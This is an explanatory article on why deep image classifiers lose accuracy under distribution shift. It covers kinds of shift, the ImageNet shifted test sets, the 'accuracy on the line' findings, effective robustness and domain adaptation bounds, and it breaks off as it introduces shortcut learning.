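# Why deep image models generalise poorly under distribution shift, and what semantically rich pretrained features contribute

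## Distribution shift and how image classifiers are trained

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through example pictures. These networks make few mistakes on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, but they often make many more when the kind of picture changes, for example from photographs to drawings, to an unusual viewpoint, or to a camera in a new place. Some of these mistakes are on pictures that no person would find difficult.

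Distribution shift is a difference between training and test data. Researchers disagree about why it reduces accuracy so much. One explanation is that networks trained on labelled photographs never learn features that follow the meaning of a picture, while models trained on huge collections of captioned web images do. CLIP is the best known of these models.

The standard example of distribution shift is a classifier that fails to recognise cows in unusual settings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the output of a commercial image tagger for three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph taken on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another, the tags included "mammal" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization*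 (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which most cows in the training set stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to tell the animals apart by the colour of the landscape. With some drawings of cows added to the test pictures, this example illustrates most of the distinctions below.

### From picture to label

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence, $f = w \circ \phi$. The first, $\phi$, is the backbone. It turns the picture $x$ into a vector, a list of numbers called features. The widely used network ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them. One feature might be high when the picture contains something horn-shaped, and another when much of it is green, though real features are rarely so easy to name. The second function, $w$, is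 usually a linear classifier. For each label, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then picks the label with the highest total. The difficult processing therefore happens in the backbone. If the backbone gives a drawn cow and a drawn camel the same feature vector, no linear classifier can separate them.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, which is large when the output for picture $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. What an engineer would like to minimise is the expected loss over every picture the classifier will ever meet. Nobody has those pictures. The engineer has $n$ labelled examples, and so minimises the average loss on them:

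$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and ignores the source of each one. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in another. This difference suggests that cows and grass are only loosely associated, but pooling discards that information.

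A low average loss on the training images implies a low expected loss on new images only if the new ones are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The usual test meets this condition because engineers shuffle the data before setting part of it aside to measure accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that data does not come shuffled in nature. They give the example of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. A cow classifier that relies on grass will easily pass such a test, because the cows in the test set are standing on grass too.

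Few people now train an image classifier from scratch. Training usually starts with a backbone pretrained on a very large general dataset. For years this was mostly ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled pictures, nearly all of them photographs. To adapt the model to a particular task, practitioners discard the old linear classifier, keep the backbone (typically all the layers before the last linear one, as Zhai (2025) describes in *Contextures*) and attach a new classifier for the new labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) defines two common ways to train the result. Linear probing freezes the backbone $\phi$ and updates only the last layer, so only $W$ and $b$ change in the full model $W\phi(x)+b$. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, including those in the backbone.

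*Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes a move from backbones pretrained on ImageNet labels, such as ResNet and the Vision Transformer, to Vision Transformers pretrained with CLIP, which were by then among the most widely used backbones for vision tasks.

### Kinds of shift

Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability of meeting picture $x$ together with label $y$. Distribution shift means that $p(x,y)$ at test time differs from $p(x,y)$ in training. With no further restriction the problem is hopeless. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, imagines that the pictures stay exactly as they were while every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Nothing in the pictures could reveal the change. Theorists therefore study restricted kinds of shift, and they get the main ones by factorising the joint probability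 in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Holding one factor fixed while its partner changes gives the first three rows below. The fourth describes groups within the data.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the pictures | $p(y \mid x)$, the label of a given picture | Photographs of cows and camels in training, drawings of them at test time |
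| Label shift | $p(y)$, how common each label is | $p(x \mid y)$, what each class looks like | Half the training pictures show cows; 95% of the test pictures do, and the cows look no different |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | The training labels call all cattle "cow"; a farmer reserves the word for adult females, so a photograph of a bull changes its label |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups in the data | The distribution within each group | Cows on beaches rise from 2% of the cow pictures to half |

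Pictures of cows on beaches and drawings of cows are both examples of covariate shift, because the correct label is still "cow". The beach pictures are also an example of subpopulation shift if the training set contained at least a few of them.

Sources sometimes classify similar examples differently. The textbook chapter gives American names for soft drinks as an example of concept shift, while Wong (2022), in the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, classifies "soda" and "pop" as covariate shift. Both can be right, because the word is part of the input for a program that reads text but is the label for one that labels photographs of cans. Wong also illustrates subpopulation shift with a change from equal numbers of dogs and cats to nine dogs for every cat. If the task is to tell dogs from cats, this is the same as label shift, because the groups are the classes.

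Real data seldom fits a single row of the table, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow as assumptions for common tasks. For example, Beery and colleagues use data from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A camera in a new place records a new background, which changes how each species looks in the pictures, and a different mixture of species.

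Both cow cases are covariate shift, but the textbook remedy can be applied only to the cows on beaches. During training, one multiplies the loss on each picture by the ratio of its probability under the test distribution to its probability under the training distribution. If beach cows rise from 2% to 50% of the cow pictures, each beach cow in the training set gets a weight of 25. In practice one has to estimate the ratio, which requires a sample of test pictures but not their labels. The method fails for drawings because the training set has none, so the denominator is zero and there is no picture to weight.

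Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, built a pair of measures around a closely related distinction. They suppose that some features of a picture decide its label, such as the shape of the animal, while others do not, such as the background or the style of drawing. Let $z$ be a feature of the latter sort, with probability $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test time. Diversity shift comes from values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels. For a feature with separate values, rather than a continuous range, the two measures are

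$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in S} |p(z)-q(z)|$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \in T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|$$

where $S$ holds the values found on one side only and $T$ the values that both sides share. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that cows and camels are equally common, and that in training 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. In the test set, 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on grass. Each background still makes up half the pictures, so diversity shift is 0. But the probability of "cow" given grass falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while that of "camel" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The reverse happens on sand, so the inner sum is 1.6 for each background and correlation shift is 0.8. If the backgrounds instead stay as they were in training but drawings replace all the test photographs,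 the feature that changes is image style. "Photograph" occurs only in training and "drawing" only in testing, so for this feature diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0.

So cows on beaches are a correlation shift, at least where the training set has camels on sand. Had it contained no sand at all, the beach would be a new value of the background and the shift would be one of diversity. There is no conflict with the table, which speaks of whole pictures: the label of any given picture never changes, while the label that usually goes with sand does. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates the older and newer terms slightly differently. It treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and correlation shift as the work of a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features. (Where people keep their animals would be one.)

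No real dataset comes with a list of its irrelevant features, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from, and computed both measures on the features it had learned. By this estimate, diversity shift dominates in the camera-trap pictures, probably because each camera points at one scene, so a new location brings a background that the training set does not contain. Both measures assume that label proportions and the labelling rule stay fixed, so neither covers label shift or concept shift.

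### Domains, and what counts as unseen

A domain is a group of pictures that share a source or a style, such as photographs, sketches, or everything from one camera trap. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, define it formally as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. In practice, images can be hard to sort into domains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used texture to separate photographs from renditions, their word for sketches, paintings and other depictions of things. A picture that preserves fine texture counts as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. They still needed a third class for collages, pictures of text and other awkward cases, and their classifiers put about a quarter of some 200 million web images in it.

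In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe training and test data as mixtures of domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and only the proportions differ. In domain generalisation, none of the test domains occur in training. One of their datasets, made up of satellite images, combines the two. Its test images come from later years than the training images (new domains) but from the same regions, and models are scored on the region where they do worst. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues concede that the distinction is not always clear, since a domain may be present in training but very rare.

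Domain generalisation differs from domain adaptation in the data available to the engineer. Suppose a cow classifier is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and its target is pencil sketches. In domain adaptation the engineer also has some of the sketches, usually without labels but sometimes with a few, whereas in domain generalisation the engineer has none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz apply this distinction more strictly than many earlier papers did. They argue that anyone who chooses training settings, such as the step size, by accuracy on the sketches has used target data and should say so when reporting the result. Test-time training falls between the two, because it updates the model on the unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. Beery and colleagues call recognition at new camera locations domain adaptation, but their training set contains nothing from those locations, so most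 authors would now call it domain generalisation.

A method with no data from the target domain must rely on something that stays constant between the training domains and the new one. For cows, the obvious candidate is the animal's shape. Methods differ in what they assume stays constant and in how they look for it.

A test set is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) only relative to a particular training set. Sketches are OOD, or very nearly, for a model trained on ImageNet, but much less so for one trained on LAION-200M, a collection of captioned web images of the kind used to train CLIP models. By Mayilvahanan and colleagues' strict count, renditions such as drawings make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images (about 5,000) and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M (about 16 million).

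The same holds for damaged pictures. ImageNet-C is a test set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar faults, which are new to a model trained on clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with comparable faults in the web-scale LAION data, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar faults. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the general concern that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

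A model with a pretrained backbone has two training sets, and a test domain can be absent from one but present in the other. PACS, a common benchmark, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually train on three and test on the fourth. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 this way with ERM, it reached 97.8% accuracy with photographs held out and 79.1% with sketches held out. Photographs may simply be easier to classify, but the backbone had also been pretrained on more than a million of them from ImageNet.

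## How much accuracy is lost on shifted test data

The loss can be measured more cleanly than with the PACS scores by comparing one classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures with its accuracy on shifted pictures of the same classes. ImageNet became the usual dataset for this comparison because many trained ImageNet classifiers were free to download. In 2019 and 2020, researchers published five shifted test sets for it. The early results are dated, since they cover networks built between 2012 and 2020, but later claims about CLIP build on them.

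### Test sets for ImageNet classifiers

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the five. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a second test set as similar to the first as possible. They collected new photographs uploaded in about the same years to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet. They also gave paid online workers much the same task as before, picking out every picture in a grid that shows a given class. The share of workers who pick a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues drew ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies that matched those of the original test pictures.

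Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about one point, which is too small to explain these drops.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular pictures in the old test set, the newer ones should have lost more, because they had more tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop to how the pictures were chosen. When they drew a test set from the same pool using pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original. With the most frequently picked pictures, it was 2.1 points above. Small decisions about data cleaning can therefore move a model's score by 14 points,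 even though all these sets hold correctly labelled photographs from one website.

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the style of depiction. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches with the same classes and about the same number of images as ImageNet's test set. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, according to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), which credits the figure to Wang and colleagues.

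ImageNet-R tests models on renditions of objects, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos. ImageNet's original annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for renditions, then had workers filter the results and graduate students check what remained. This produced 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.1% on ordinary pictures of those classes to 36.1% on the renditions. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, with duplicates and faulty images removed, so results on the two sets are not independent.

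ObjectNet varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects but not the style of the images. Its makers paid people to photograph household objects in varied positions with a phone app. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, and 113 of those classes, with 18,574 pictures, also occur in ImageNet. The reported drop in accuracy was about 40–45%. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that the makers had run classifiers on whole cluttered scenes rather than on the box around each object, which mixes errors in finding an object with errors in recognising it. Borji also questioned some labels. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a substantial drop remained after the corrections.

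| Test set | What changes | Model | Ordinary ImageNet pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Very little: new photographs, old recipe | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | AlexNet | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions | ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation, viewpoint | Several | (varies) | about 40–45% lower |

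Comparisons between rows are rough because the models and the number of classes differ. ResNet-50 reaches 92.1% only because it is limited to 200 classes; with all 1,000, its accuracy is about 76%.

ImageNet-A does not belong in that table because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it from pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. A second filter, which stopped any one wrong prediction from dominating, cut these to 1,452, and the team chose 80 of them by hand. The full set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%, while ordinary classifiers score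 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes. The team put human accuracy at about 90%.

So different networks share many of their mistakes. But ImageNet-A's selection rule guarantees a score near zero for ResNet-50, whatever the pictures are like, so the 2% does not measure how much accuracy models lose under a natural distribution shift. Taori and colleagues plotted many models' ImageNet-A scores against their ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at exactly ResNet-50's level. Weaker models score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On the other shifted test sets, the initial drop is smaller, and accuracy then rises much more slowly as ImageNet accuracy improves.

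### Shifts from practice

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues built the WILDS collection because they doubted that results on artificial shifts carry over to real uses. Six of its ten datasets consist of images. One contains 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps. Another, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to spot tumours in slides from a hospital absent from the training set. On a third, which contains satellite images labelled by land use, one model correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

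Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in accuracy. They left out others, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places, because accuracy hardly fell. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

A dataset of shopfronts from Google Street View illustrates how the loss varies with the type of shift. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on pictures that differed in country, year or camera, changing one at a time. Testing on French shopfronts roughly doubled the error rate. Earlier years and an older camera had much less effect. The team could see differences in French architecture and shop design, but found no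 consistent visible sign of the year or the camera.

### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to transformers. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on the original one, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts. Classical theory would allow the points to fall almost anywhere, because it only limits the difference between the two accuracies by some measure of distance between the two distributions, and that limit is very loose for realistic shifts.

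For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.996$). $R^2$ is 0.984 for the WILDS satellite images and 0.997 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2, a replication of CIFAR-10, which is a ten-class set of tiny pictures. Changing a model's size, training time or regularisation, or training it on as little as 1% of the data, moved it along the line but not off it.

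The line is straight only when both axes are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the last few points are harder to gain than those in the middle. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, to both accuracies. It maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 97.7% to 2.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line would appear. Suppose every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

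$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, this accuracy is $(s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, which is linear in skill $s$. A shifted test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but its probit accuracy is also linear in $s$, so the two probit accuracies are linearly related. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true cause. In this illustration, a model would fall off the line if it had an ability that helped more on one test set than on the other and that a single number for skill could not express.

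Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes that are round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. Any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction falls near a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and its likely deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The condition that the direction is unknown matters most here, because pretraining data from elsewhere may carry information about it, in which case a pretrained model can end up above the line.

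Pretraining on ImageNet sometimes changes the line that relates accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on shifted data. On satellite images, pretrained networks follow the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on camera-trap pictures they follow a different one. Miller and colleagues guess that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with new camera positions but is of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from straight above.

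### Effective robustness

The line makes raw accuracy a poor way to compare robustness. Taori and colleagues use an example with two models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, yet it has lost 14 points where the first lost five. To take ordinary accuracy out of the comparison, they define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

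$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f))$$

$\beta$ is the accuracy expected on the shifted set from a standard model with the same accuracy on the original test set. To fit it, Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on ImageNet without extra data or special measures for robustness. They put both accuracies on the logit scale, $\log(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1 much as the probit does, and drew the best straight line through the points. Each pair of test sets needs its own $\beta$.

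For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line on the plain percentage scale is close enough for a worked example:

$$\beta(75\%) \approx 1.11 \times 75\% - 20.2\% \approx 63\%$$

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) give accuracies of roughly 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 for a typical ImageNet model, and roughly 75% and 69% for CLIP. The typical model has an effective robustness of zero, even though it loses 12 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP has an effective robustness of six points because it scores six points higher on ImageNetV2 than a typical model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

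A model can have a high $\rho$ and still be less accurate than an ordinary model on both the original and the shifted test data. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to the pixels on a set of video clips, counting a prediction as correct only if the model classified every one of several neighbouring frames correctly. The networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique produces.

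The full survey covered 204 models in 213 test conditions. Techniques that helped with artificial noise and blur mostly gave no effective robustness on new photographs. Training on far more data was the main exception, but its benefits were inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, one network trained with an additional 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, while another trained on the same 300 million had −0.23. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more pictures of the same kind do not seem to improve it.

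Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed the more pessimistic interpretation. They distorted the training pictures in complicated ways, partly by passing them through other networks with scrambled weights. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8% and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues put the model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R at 11.2 points, so both groups found an improvement on that dataset. The same kind of training did little for accuracy on pictures of French shopfronts. A technique can help a lot when textures change but hardly at all when the country changes, which is a good reason to distrust any single robustness score.

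Comparing models such as CLIP with the baseline models is also difficult because the ImageNet test set resembles the baselines' training data but not CLIP's. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers, restricted to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, on CIFAR-10 and its replications without any CIFAR training. The accuracy gap between the old and new test sets shrank but did not close. Part of the usual drop seems to come from an advantage that models have on pictures like their training data, and the rest from the new pictures being harder for them. Some of a web-trained model's effective robustness may therefore reflect the lack of this advantage on ImageNet rather than any special ability to handle shifted pictures.

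### A bias in ImageNetV2

The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 was partly a measurement artefact. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this part of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each picture, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate.

The noise was right on average, but it still skewed the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will come up heads each time and appear to match the rigged ones, but they will no longer match when flipped again. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, so a high reading there was more often due to luck than one among the original ImageNet pictures, which had already been filtered.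 The "matched" new pictures were therefore less clear examples of their class than the originals.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Reweighting the new pictures by these better estimates reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Using a statistical model of the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Even that may be too high, because the model does not account for some workers being stricter than others.

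The corrected accuracies still lie on a line, with a slope of about 1.01 instead of 1.13, and some models still do better than others on the same 10,000 pictures. But the correction changes what six points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 can mean. If standard models lose only 3.6 points on properly matched pictures, a model that lost nothing would have an effective robustness of 3.6. Some of the six points would then reflect skill with unclear pictures rather than resistance to a change of source. That skill is still worth having, particularly since the people tested on both sets did about equally well on each, according to Taori and colleagues. But ImageNetV2 is a weak test of distribution shift in the everyday sense. The drops in accuracy on sketches and renditions are several times larger, and this correction does not apply to them.

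### Where the line breaks down

On some datasets, accuracy on ordinary test data barely predicts accuracy on shifted data. In the best-known case, Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. Miller and colleagues also added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the $R^2$ between ordinary and shifted accuracy fell to 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the pictures, it was 0.93.

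Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. With more passes, nearly all ten networks became slightly more accurate at the familiar hospitals and less accurate at the new one. The accuracies covered a narrow range, but the range became much wider and the trade-off obvious when they trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another.

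Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward trends vanished and the points spread vertically instead. Many studies also pick models by their accuracy on familiar data, which discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets.

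The cows and camels with swapped backgrounds are the simplest case of how this happens. A classifier that relies more on grass does better in training and worse after the swap. Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where adding one more misleading feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negative.

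It is hard to say how common such cases are, and Teney and colleagues do not claim to know. They suggest informally that mild shifts such as ImageNetV2 give a rising line and that a reversal becomes more likely as the shift grows. Without a stable line there is no sensible $\beta$, so effective robustness should not be computed. The measure is well founded for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where the fit is good, but has no clear meaning on Camelyon17.

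### Newer test sets

Most of these sets were designed for models trained on ImageNet, and web-scale training has made their scores harder to interpret. Li and colleagues built LAION-C in 2025 to replace ImageNet-C, the set of blurred and noisy photographs. Scores on the older robustness sets were levelling off, and nobody could tell whether models had become more robust or had been trained on the test distortions. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions chosen to be rare even in web data. Many current models, including large commercial ones that answer questions about pictures, had serious difficulty with them. Yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers in the same experiment, so at least on this kind of shift, the strongest models no longer fail where people find the task easy.

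Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* to test large vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. They could not define "unseen" by source or style because they could not inspect the training data of most such models. To find such objects, they used CLIP-type models to score how well each picture matches the name of an object in it, and looked for unexpectedly poor scores. Objects that all the scoring models flagged went into a hard group of about 18,000 yes-or-no items, and those that only some flagged went into an easier group of about 22,000. People then checked the results.

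All the objects belong to common categories, yet the ten vision-language models that Lin and colleagues tested did notably worse on them than on ordinary items. This result needs the same caution as results on ImageNet-A, because the items were selected for being difficult for models, and many vision-language models contain an image encoder trained in much the same way as the models used for selection. Lin and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the drop also appears in closed commercial models. The drop still measures performance on objects that CLIP-like models have difficulty matching, rather than the accuracy lost when the camera moves or drawings replace photographs.

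## Why training favours features that fail on new data

These drops in accuracy are consistent with learning theory, whose usual guarantee covers only new pictures from the same distribution as the training data. Guarantees for other distributions exist but are much weaker, and they don't explain why training so often settles on features that stop working when the distribution changes.

### A guarantee with little force

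Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known guarantee of this kind, for tasks with two labels. Write $S$ for the source domain, which supplies the training data, and $T$ for the target domain, where the classifier has to work. Let $h$ be any classifier from a class $\mathcal{H}$, for instance all networks of a certain design, with error rates $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ in the two domains. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow,

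$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error that ordinary training reduces. The second is half of a divergence between the domains, and its definition involves no labels:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr\nolimits_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr\nolimits_T[h \neq h']\right|$$

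Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on source pictures and how often they disagree on target pictures, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier $h^*$, the classifier in the class for which that sum is smallest. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good target classifier.

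The bound follows from combining three facts. $h$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose the source is photographs of cows and camels, and the target is drawings of them. A rich class of networks will contain one that outputs "cow" for every photograph and "camel" for every drawing, and another that outputs "cow" for everything. These two agree on every photograph and disagree on every drawing, so half the divergence is 1. The upper bound on the error on drawings is then at least 100%, which any classifier satisfies. The same happens whenever the domains barely overlap and some network in the class can tell them apart.

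*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) says the bound is loose because this search covers both members of the pair. The worst pair in the class may not resemble the network that training produces.

Later bounds have not helped much in practice. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 of them and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed the whole bound. They computed four themselves under favourable conditions, using a digit task and an X-ray task with overlapping domains and a fixed labelling rule. All four exceeded 100% error. Some became useful when the network was first trained on part of the data, because the bound then grew only with how far the weights moved afterwards. Much of the looseness therefore came from the flexibility of neural networks rather than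 from the shift. But this improvement depended on overlap, which photographs and drawings lack. The four did not include Ben-David and colleagues' bound, because nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels or compute the divergence for a neural network.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes a popular way to apply the theory, which is to look for features that have the same distribution in both domains while keeping the source error low. The paper points out that this reduces the first two terms of the bound but cannot succeed if $\lambda$ is large. For example, a backbone might give drawn cows the same features as photographed camels, and drawn camels the same features as photographed cows. It could then match the two distributions perfectly and still get every drawing wrong.

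An upper limit on the error can't explain why the error is high. That depends on which features training selects.

### Why the most accurate classifier uses a shortcut

A core feature predicts the label in every setting where the task comes up, while a shortcut feature predicts it only in the training data. For the cow classifier, the animal's shape is a core feature and the colour of the ground is a shortcut. When a network comes to depend on shortcuts, researchers call this shortcut learning.

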